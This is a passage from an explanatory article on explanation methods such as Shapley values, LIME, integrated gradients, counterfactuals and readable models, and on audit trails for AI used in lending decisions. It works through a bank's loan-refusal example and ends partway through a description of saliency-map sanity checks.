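# Explanation methods and audit trails for deployed AI, and why companies have been slow to adopt them

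## What explanations and audit trails are meant to do

Explanation methods and audit trails are tools for checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use. An explanation method gives people a reason for a system's output or describes how the system works. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs, versions, actions and approvals, which an organisation keeps for others to check later. Lawmakers and researchers have been asking for both for years, but companies have adopted them unevenly.

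Suppose someone fills in a paper form at a bank branch to borrow $12,000 for a car. A clerk types the answers into a computer. A model, a program that turns information about a case into a prediction, estimates a 23% chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 20%, so it refuses the loan. The applicant asks why. The bank's engineers ask whether the model made a mistake. Eight months later, after the bank has replaced the model with a newer version, a regulator asks what happened that day.

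The applicant needs an explanation, the regulator needs an audit trail, and the engineers need both. An explanation method run on the applicant's case might show that her short time in her current job counted most heavily against her, and that her existing debts counted considerably less. She can act on that or dispute it. The audit trail records which data went in, which version of the model scored them, what came out, who set the limit at 20% and who approved that version for use.

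Suppose the applicant wrote that she had been in her job for 14 months and the clerk typed 4. With the right figure, the model would have put the risk at 17% and the bank would have lent her the money. The explanation is correct, because the model did mark her down for a short time in the job, but it doesn't show that the figure was wrong. She may well notice the error, since she knows how long she has worked there, but to prove it she needs a record that holds both her form and the figure that reached the model. A record without an explanation might list forty inputs, a version number and a score of 23%, but not which input tipped the decision, so she wouldn't know which one to check.

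Explaining a decision long after it was made requires both tools. To explain the refusal eight months later, the bank has to run its explanation method on the version of the model that made the decision, using the data that version received. If the bank kept only the new version, it will be explaining that version's output instead of the original refusal.

### What a refused borrower can already ask for

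American lenders already owe refused applicants a limited explanation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, set out what that explanation must include. It is not sufficient to tell an applicant that she missed a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. The lender must name the main factors that its system actually scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan (the official example is "age of automobile"). It does not have to describe how or why a factor hurt her application, so "length of employment" would probably be enough.

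The CFPB also wrote in the circular that lenders cannot use a model's being too complex to understand as a defence, and that they may not use a model if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that explanation methods applied to a finished model from outside only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for more opaque models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons did not depend on it, because that duty is in the statute itself (U.S. Code, 2020).

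The duty to keep records is thinner. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* rule, a lender must hold on to a consumer's application, the other information it used to judge it, and the reasons it gave, for 25 months. But a lender whose computer decides purely from typed-in items may keep just those items, and need not store the complete written form. In the example, then, the bank could lawfully throw away the sheet with "14" on it and keep the "4". Nor does the rule mention the version of the model, so a bank could comply in full and still have no idea which model refused her. (The official commentary lists carbon copies and microfiche among the acceptable formats, which gives some idea of its age.)

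Colorado will soon fill part of this gap. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reported that from 1 January 2027 banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant who saw "4 months" on that list would spot the error without an explanation method.

A regulator may be looking for unfair lending across many decisions, not just a typing error in one. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. Time in a job might be one such proxy, since younger people have had less time to build it up. To test this, an examiner needs to know how much weight the model gave to time in the job. The examiner also needs the records of many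 decisions to compare applicants who differ in age and little else, because even a good explanation of one refused loan cannot show whether there is a pattern.

### The basic terms

The bank's model uses information about each applicant, such as income, debts and months in the job. These inputs are called features. Training, rather than anyone at the bank, determines how much each feature counts. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past examples, in this case old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A loan officer can read a model with a dozen such numbers like a points table, but if the model has millions, even the engineers who trained it may not know why it refused a particular person. Explanation methods are meant to help people find out why.

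Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write prose. It can also give a reason for its output, though the reason may be unreliable. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as calling software tools or sending messages. If the bank used an agent to process loan applications, the agent might read the form, request a credit report, run the scoring model and email the refusal. The audit trail would then have to cover every step, including failed steps that the agent retried.

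EU law distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys its scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. This makes a refusal harder to reconstruct, because the firm is likely to hold the training and version history while the bank holds the applications and letters.

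An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, and can be done by insiders or outsiders. Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. An auditor might check a sample of the bank's refusals against lending law. A certifier might confirm, without examining any refusals, that the bank's procedures for managing its models meet a published standard.

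### Reliability, repeatability and accountability

People usually recommend these tools for one of three benefits, and a bank can get any one of them without the others.

Reliability means performing as intended under the conditions of use. An explanation can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons, such as an image-recognition system that identified horses by a copyright tag on the horse pictures. Engineers can also use an audit trail to review failures and near misses for a common cause, such as one branch where the typed figures keep failing to match the forms.

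Repeatability means that the same system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. An audit trail can support this by recording the input and the system version, so that someone can rerun the case and compare the outputs. An explanation adds less, although it can show engineers that something has changed if a second run produces the same score for different reasons. Repeatability is the least demanding of the three goals, because a consistent system can still be wrong. The bank's model could refuse the applicant every time it received a 4, even though she deserved the loan.

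Accountability means being able to establish whether people followed the rules, who is responsible, and what consequences follow. An explanation can help by giving a reason for the decision that a court or regulator can check against the rules. An audit trail can help by linking the decision to a version of the system and to the people who approved that version, which is partly why the EU's AI Act requires logging. For this evidence to hold anyone accountable, someone outside the bank needs the power to demand it and the means to act on it.

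### Where the two ideas come from

The term "audit trail" comes from accounting, where it means the detailed documents behind the totals in a ledger. An auditor can use them to trace a figure back to the transactions that produced it. Computer security adopted the idea. A computer's audit log records who opened, changed or deleted what, and the process that writes it normally runs with privileges that ordinary users lack, so they can't stop it or edit the log. In May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a broader version for financial markets, weeks after a "flash crash" in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Its consolidated audit trail would track every order from receipt, through routing and any changes, to cancellation or execution.

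The demand for reasons entered American law through consumer credit. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (U.S. Congress, 1976) gave lenders thirty days to notify applicants of a decision and gave refused applicants a right to the specific reasons. The Act already provided for automated scoring, allowing lenders to use an "empirically derived credit system" that took age into account if it was statistically sound and did not count old age against anyone. The CFPB later wrote that Congress expected lenders who had to explain themselves to be less inclined to discriminate, and expected applicants who knew the reasons to be able to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on misinformation. The applicant with the mistyped 4 is close to the case legislators had in mind. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) recalled in a speech that by 1997 one of his predecessors was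 already remarking on the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting.

Explainable AI developed separately, within computer science. In the early 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing blood infections, which could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A trained neural network, a model made of many layers of simple interconnected calculations, contains no such list, and by the 1990s researchers were studying whether they could extract one. Interest grew in the 2010s, when the use of algorithms in criminal sentencing and credit became controversial. In the same decade DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme to produce models that people could understand without a great loss of performance. Much of the field's work since then has gone into feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised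 or lowered the output, often using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, combined these ideas in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that technical practices make systems reliable, management makes organisations safe, and independent oversight gives outsiders grounds for trust. Audit trails come first on his list of technical practices, and he models them on the flight data recorder. Roboticists had made a similar proposal a few years earlier, for an "ethical black box" in every robot, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Shneiderman also gave flash crashes as an example of records being useful for more than assigning blame, since market managers with adequate trade logs can often repair the damage.

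By October the scheme had grown to fifteen recommendations. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) assigns five to the software team, including audit trails and "explainable user interfaces"; five to the organisation, including reporting near misses and setting up internal review boards; and five to the industry, including insurers who compensate people for AI failures and external audits by accounting firms. Later work has mostly elaborated this scheme. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates it with government regulation as a separate level, whereas Shneiderman had included regulation under industry. University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* describes a proposal for yearly audits, modelled on financial audits, that would draw on audit trails.

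The argument relies heavily on a comparison with aviation, which is weaker for a bank. After a plane crash, everyone knows that something went wrong, and investigators look for the flight recorder. A borrower whom the bank has wrongly refused usually doesn't challenge the decision. Unless someone gives her a reason she can recognise as mistaken, nobody has much cause to check the log. Her case is a better argument for keeping explanations and records together than the aviation comparison is.

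Critics of the proposal had a more practical objection, that AI was moving too fast for most software teams to make time for such luxuries. Shneiderman answered that audit trails take effort at the start but lead to fewer failures and lower costs. Whether that persuades a bank depends partly on who is harmed by the failures. In the example, the applicant goes without the car, while the bank loses the interest on one sound loan and may never find out.

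## How explanation methods work

Most explanation methods work by changing a model's input and measuring how the output changes. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 published methods into one framework. Each method removes part of the input, records how the model behaves without it, and uses the result to measure how much that part mattered. Many of these methods need no access to the inside of the model, so a bank can use them on a scoring model it bought from a software firm, even if it can only submit cases and read the scores. Other methods use the model's internal numbers. A developer can also avoid the need for these methods by building a model simple enough for people to read.

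### Shapley values

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the Shapley value, which dates from 1953, using the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The owner wants to know how much each employee contributes. If the employees arrive one at a time, each adds an amount to the profit that depends on who is already there. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival.

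SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's output among its inputs, much as a company might divide its profit among employees. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods all assign each input a number so that the total approximates the output. They proved that, among methods of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The numbers plus a starting value add up exactly to the output. An input that is missing from the case gets zero. If a developer changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

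The bank's model has too many inputs to work through by hand, so this example uses a smaller model with three: income (I), debt (D) and late payments (L). Its output is the probability of approval, so a negative contribution counts against the applicant. The average applicant gets 0.60 and this one gets 0.20. The table gives v(S), the expected output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the others are left out.

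| Inputs included (S) | Expected probability of approval, v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| I | 0.50 |
| D | 0.45 |
| L | 0.40 |
| I, D | 0.40 |
| I, L | 0.30 |
| D, L | 0.30 |
| I, D, L | 0.20 |

If income comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.50, a loss of 0.10. If debt is already in, income only lowers it from 0.45 to 0.40, a loss of 0.05. Three inputs can arrive in six orders:

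| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, L | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| I, L, D | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| D, I, L | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| D, L, I | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| L, I, D | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| L, D, I | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| **Average** | **−0.092** | **−0.117** | **−0.192** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to −0.40, which is exactly the gap between the average applicant's 0.60 and her 0.20. The usual formula does the same job without listing the orders:

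φ_i = Σ over S of |S|!(n−|S|−1)!/n! · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

Here φ_i is the value for input i, n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that doesn't contain i. The term in square brackets is the change when i joins the set. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i (|S| is the size of the set, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1). With three inputs the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both of the other inputs, and 1/6 when it holds one of them. So for income:

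φ_I = 1/3 (0.50 − 0.60) + 1/6 (0.40 − 0.45) + 1/6 (0.30 − 0.40) + 1/3 (0.20 − 0.30) ≈ −0.092

For debt:

φ_D = 1/3 (0.45 − 0.60) + 1/6 (0.40 − 0.50) + 1/6 (0.30 − 0.40) + 1/3 (0.20 − 0.30) ≈ −0.117

And for late payments:

φ_L = 1/3 (0.40 − 0.60) + 1/6 (0.30 − 0.50) + 1/6 (0.30 − 0.45) + 1/3 (0.20 − 0.40) ≈ −0.192

The bank could now tell her that late payments counted most against her. A Shapley value divides up the gap between her chance and the average applicant's. It doesn't predict what would happen if she changed something, so the bank could not tell her that one fewer late payment would raise her chance by 0.19, although people may well read the number that way.

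### What it means to leave an input out

The example took the eight values of v(S) as given. In practice, the program that computes the explanation has to produce them, but a model built for three inputs generally won't run on only one. The program therefore has to fill in the missing inputs, and Chen and colleagues describe three common ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to use a single stand-in value, called a baseline. Zero is a popular choice but can be a bad one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that takes height, weight and sex. If the developer codes men as 0, a man's sex gets an attribution of zero. If the developer codes men as 1 and adjusts the model so that its output stays the same, the same man's sex gets an attribution of −10.

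The second way, called the marginal approach, is to use values from other people. To estimate v(I), the program keeps the applicant's income, substitutes the debt and late payments of a hundred past applicants, one applicant at a time, and averages the hundred outputs. This is fairly easy to run, but it can create implausible applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such cases can produce misleading attributions, because the model's training data may have included nothing like them.

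The conditional approach takes values only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already included. If her income is low, the program draws debts from other people with low incomes. The combinations are realistic, but very few people may match. Chen and colleagues point out, for example, that hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall. This approach can also give weight to an input that the model never uses. In one model that used health data to predict deaths, body mass index received a high attribution although it was not an input. It was correlated with two of the actual inputs, arm circumference and blood pressure.

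The marginal approach is better for an engineer looking for a bug, who wants to know what the model actually uses. But a regulator who suspects that the model is using time in a job as a proxy for age may prefer the conditional approach, because it can give weight to age even when the model never receives it.

A chart labeled "SHAP" doesn't show which approach the bank took. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent, which gives the marginal version. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent, and income and debt seldom are. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind published attributions. At a minimum,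 a bank would record which stand-in values it used, since a different choice could change the main reason given for refusing an applicant.

### Getting by with fewer evaluations

Each input can be in or out, so n inputs make 2ⁿ sets, and an exact calculation needs v(S) for all of them. That is 8 values for three inputs and about 1.1 trillion for forty. Under the marginal approach, each value is an average over many runs of the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

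Programs therefore estimate the Shapley values. Some average over a sample of the orders of arrival. Kernel SHAP instead samples the sets and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. Lundberg and Lee derived weights for the sets that make the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values if the program uses every set, and close to them if it uses a sample.

A sample can be small. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared eleven estimators on a budget of roughly 100 evaluations per input. For a health dataset with 79 inputs, that meant 5,864 evaluations instead of about 6 × 10²³. Many estimators sample each set together with its complement, the set of everything it leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues explained why this works so well by proving that Shapley values depend only on the differences within such pairs. In the loan example,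 income alone pairs with debt and late payments together. If v(I) and v(DL) both rose by 0.05, none of the three attributions would change. Their estimator, which fits only these differences, had the best average rank across eight tasks.

Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different numbers, and if two inputs are nearly tied, the order of the reasons can flip. A bank can avoid this by fixing and recording the seed, the number that starts the random sampling.

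Tree models often need no sampling. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has more than one late payment, and many commercial models add up the answers of hundreds of trees. TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid listing every set of inputs. The most common version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, handles a left-out input by following both branches and weighting each by the share of training cases that took it. If 30% of past applicants had more than one late payment, that branch gets a weight of 30%.

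Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, call the path-dependent variant the most widely used in practice and describe a faster way to compute it. On their benchmarks, the new version ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the old one on an ordinary processor, and they have merged it into XGBoost, a popular library for building tree models. They acknowledge that the path-dependent variant can give different explanations for two trees whose outputs are always the same. Some developers train a tree model to imitate a more complicated system, then explain the tree. This is quick, but the explanation applies to the tree, so someone has to check how well the tree matches the original system.

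### LIME

A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this idea to build LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain the refused loan, LIME would invent several thousand applicants by altering the real one's details and run the bank's model on each. It would then fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, counting the invented applicants who resemble her most more heavily than the rest. The simple model is called a local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation.

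More formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model and π sets how much weight each invented case gets. L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted cases, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of words that an explanation could use.

In one example from the LIME paper, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It was right on 94% of messages outside its training set. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. An engineer who checked only the accuracy score would have missed this, and the classifier would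 have been of little use on messages from other sources.

LIME's design limits what it can explain. A surrogate that can only switch patches of an image on or off can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia covers the whole picture. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. That seems like the minimum a bank should do before sending LIME's reasons to an applicant.

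Someone also has to decide what counts as close. A wide setting would include most of the bank's customers, and a narrow one might leave too few useful cases to fit. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for setting its weights by rule of thumb, because the resulting attributions may not add up to the model's output. Kernel SHAP is essentially LIME with weights chosen so that the attributions do add up.

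### Integrated gradients

For a neural network, a computer can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. The gradient can be used to measure an input's importance, but it fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input appears not to matter, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if the input were 0.

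Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fixed this by adding up gradients along the way. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real case. The integral is the average gradient for input i along the line between them, and the formula multiplies it by the change in that input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The input changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which is correct.

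The attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the real case and its output for the baseline, so engineers can easily check the arithmetic. The program samples the gradient at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. Kernel SHAP would need far more computation for an image with thousands of pixels. But integrated gradients needs access to the network's gradients, and it is useless for decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

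The baseline matters here too. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which contains no objects. The equivalent for a borrower is less clear. An applicant with zero income, zero debt and zero late payments would be unusual, and the lack of debt and late payments would count in their favor.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different answers even when both are computed correctly. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and a real case of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the real case. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither number raises the output while the other is at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.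 They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to meet a list of reasonable conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since provided new sets of conditions that do single it out.

The method's record in debugging is probably a better reason to use it than the uniqueness proofs. Sundararajan and colleagues ran it on a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. On a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

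### Counterfactual explanations

Unlike these methods, a counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. They argued that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that explanations can do all of this without describing how the model works.

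Take a lender that uses a simple scorecard (separate from the three-input model above):

score = 50 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × late payments

A lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two late payments starts with 50 points, gains 20 for her income and loses 20 for the late payments. Her score is 50, so the lender refuses her. She would have scored 60 with one late payment instead of two (50 + 20 − 10), with an income of $60,000 and both late payments (50 + 30 − 20), or with an income of only $20,000 and no late payments (50 + 10). Each of these is a correct counterfactual explanation of the same refusal.

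Shapley values are easy to compute for this scorecard. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent, each input's attribution is its weight times its difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000 and has one late payment, for a score of 65. Her income then gets 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 and her late payments get −10 × (2 − 1) = −10, which together explain why she scored 50 instead of 65. These attributions show how much each input lowered her score, but unlike counterfactuals, they don't show what changes would get her the loan. If she raised her income to the average, for example, she would score 55 and still be refused.

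With a complicated model, a program has to search for counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues run training in reverse, holding the model fixed and adjusting the applicant, to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version of it and y′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises the difference between the model's output for x′ and y′, and the second penalises the difference between x′ and x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

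Which change the program reports then depends on d, the measure of distance, because $20,000 and one late payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants, then adding the results. If incomes typically vary by $15,000 and late payments by one, the $20,000 raise counts as 1.33 and the late payment as 1, so the program reports the late payment as the smaller change. At a lender whose customers' incomes vary by $25,000, the raise counts as only 0.8, so the program reports the raise instead, even for the same applicant and scorecard.

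Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. With ordinary squared distance, the program suggested grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4, and it gave one student a race of 0.3. After they scaled the distances and restricted race to valid values, the suggestions became readable. One student, for example, would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 34. For the Black students in the sample, the program also changed their race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

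Someone therefore has to choose among valid counterfactuals, and the nearest isn't always the best choice. The applicant can't undo a late payment, but she can check whether it really was late. A lender that doesn't want its records questioned might prefer to tell her about her income. If she then gets a raise by changing employers, her time in the job drops to zero, and a model that counts both could refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues' basic method ignores such links between factors, although they recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals instead of only the nearest.

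Counterfactuals are particularly good at exposing wrong data. The borrower whose 14 months in a job were recorded as 4 might hear that the bank would have approved her at 9 months. She would know at once that something was wrong, which she might not learn from an attribution alone.

### Concepts and examples

Attributions are harder to use when the individual inputs mean nothing to people. A doctor who wants to know why a network flagged an X-ray would find it hard to interpret scores for individual pixels. A heat map can show which part of the image affected the result, but not what the network detected there.

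In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for explaining a network's decisions using concepts such as "striped". To use the method, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a person first collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 images for a concept. At every layer, the network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called activations. A program finds the boundary that best separates the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The direction straight across this boundary represents "more striped".

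The program then takes pictures of zebras, nudges their activations in that direction and checks whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does. A score of 0.9 would mean that stripes raise the "zebra" score in nine pictures out of ten.

Any collection of pictures will produce some direction, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, stripes mattered to classifying zebras, and red to classifying fire engines. The method can also reveal associations that nobody built in. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

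TCAV describes a whole class of outputs, so it won't explain why the network called one picture a zebra. It also tests only the concepts that someone thinks to check. For example, it won't show that a network relies on the labels on a hospital's X-rays unless someone collects examples of those labels.

Example-based explanations compare a new case with old ones. In one version, a network trained to identify birds learns typical parts of each species, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classifies a new bird by how closely its parts match them. These matches are both the explanation and the calculation that produced the answer, so this kind of network is easier to understand than a black box but harder than a model that people can read directly.

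### Models that people can read directly

The scorecard doesn't require an explanation method, because an applicant can work out her score by hand, see how much each late payment lowered it, and list every change that would have been enough for approval. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences should use models like this wherever possible. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

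Rudin's main argument is about faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person reading it usually can't tell where. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well can give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a model that includes race could fit the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

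She also points out that typing errors are more likely when a model needs more inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 33% of forms with 40 entries and 3% of forms with three.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data that arrive as meaningful, organised inputs, such as those on a loan form. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. A computer found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

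In 2018, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box credit-scoring model and then explain it. One team instead submitted a model that people could read without a separate explanation. It performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin suspects that this happens often because many different models fit limited data almost equally well. If there are enough such models, some of them are probably simple. But finding a simple one takes more computing and more knowledge of the subject than training a black box on the same data. A company also may not be able to charge much for three rules that anyone could copy.

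Defenders of explanation methods reasonably reply that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets (Lundberg and Lee), that replacing a model that already works well can be costly (Kim and colleagues), and that a method that works on any model will also work on future ones (Ribeiro and colleagues). Readable models also suit some types of data better than others. A points table with an entry for every pixel would be no more readable than a neural network, and no existing scorecard can generate text. Rudin accepts that readable models are harder to define for images, but she reports that the networks that compare birds' parts were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

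For the bank in the example, her side has the stronger argument. Simple models tend to do well with inputs like income, debts and months in a job, although one contest and one county's records don't show that they always will. A readable model would not solve every problem, because its owner can still keep it secret, as a bank can with a scorecard. COMPAS itself might be readable if its owner published it.

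Rudin proposed that organisations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal, puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the model, and predicts that very few black boxes would remain in these jobs under such a rule. As a milder alternative, Rudin proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A bank could do that fairly cheaply, because it already has records of past loans on which to compare the models.

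## How far an explanation can be trusted

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that her late payments counted most against her. That reason might not be faithful to what the model computed. It might also be unstable, meaning that the bank might have given her a different reason if it had retrained the model or picked another explanation method. Or it might be faithful and stable but still not help her, because she can't tell from it what to check or change. These problems need separate tests because a method can avoid one and still have another. For example, a method that blamed every refusal on late payments would be perfectly stable but often unfaithful to the model.

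### Deletion tests

The faithfulness of an explanation is hard to test because there is usually no right answer to compare it with. Engineers use explanation methods because they don't already know why the model made a particular decision.

A deletion test checks whether an attribution ranking is faithful to the model. Engineers rank the inputs by attribution, then remove them one at a time, starting from the top, and record the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the first removals should change the output most. The engineers then repeat the process with a rival or random ranking and compare how quickly the output changes.

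In the three-input loan model, Shapley values rank late payments first, debt second and income third. Removing the inputs in that order raises the applicant's chance of approval from 0.20 to 0.40, then 0.50, then 0.60. If another explanation ranked income ahead of debt, removing the inputs in its order would raise the chance to 0.40, then 0.45, then 0.60. Removing two inputs closes 0.30 of the 0.40 gap in the Shapley order and 0.25 in the other, so the Shapley ranking is slightly better by this measure.

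To "remove" an applicant's debt, a test has to fill in another value, as a program does when it computes the attributions. A test that uses the same stand-in values as the explanation method will tend to favour that method. If the stand-ins produce implausible applicants, the output may change because the case is strange, not because the model has lost information it relied on.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant called remove-and-retrain, which avoids strange inputs. Engineers retrain the model without the top-ranked inputs and measure how far its accuracy falls. But this tests a new model instead of the one the bank used to refuse the loan applicant. If the engineers remove income, the new model may recover much of the same information from applicants' debts, and accuracy may hardly fall even though the original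 model relied heavily on income. A bank that bought its model from a software firm may also be unable to retrain it.

### Randomisation checks

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone erases that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to the network's output.

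"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. In the first, researchers computed a trained network's saliency map for a picture of a bird. They then replaced the numbers in the network's layers with random ones, starting with the top layer, the one nearest the output, and working down until the whole network was random. At each step they computed the map again and measured how closely it resembled the original. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

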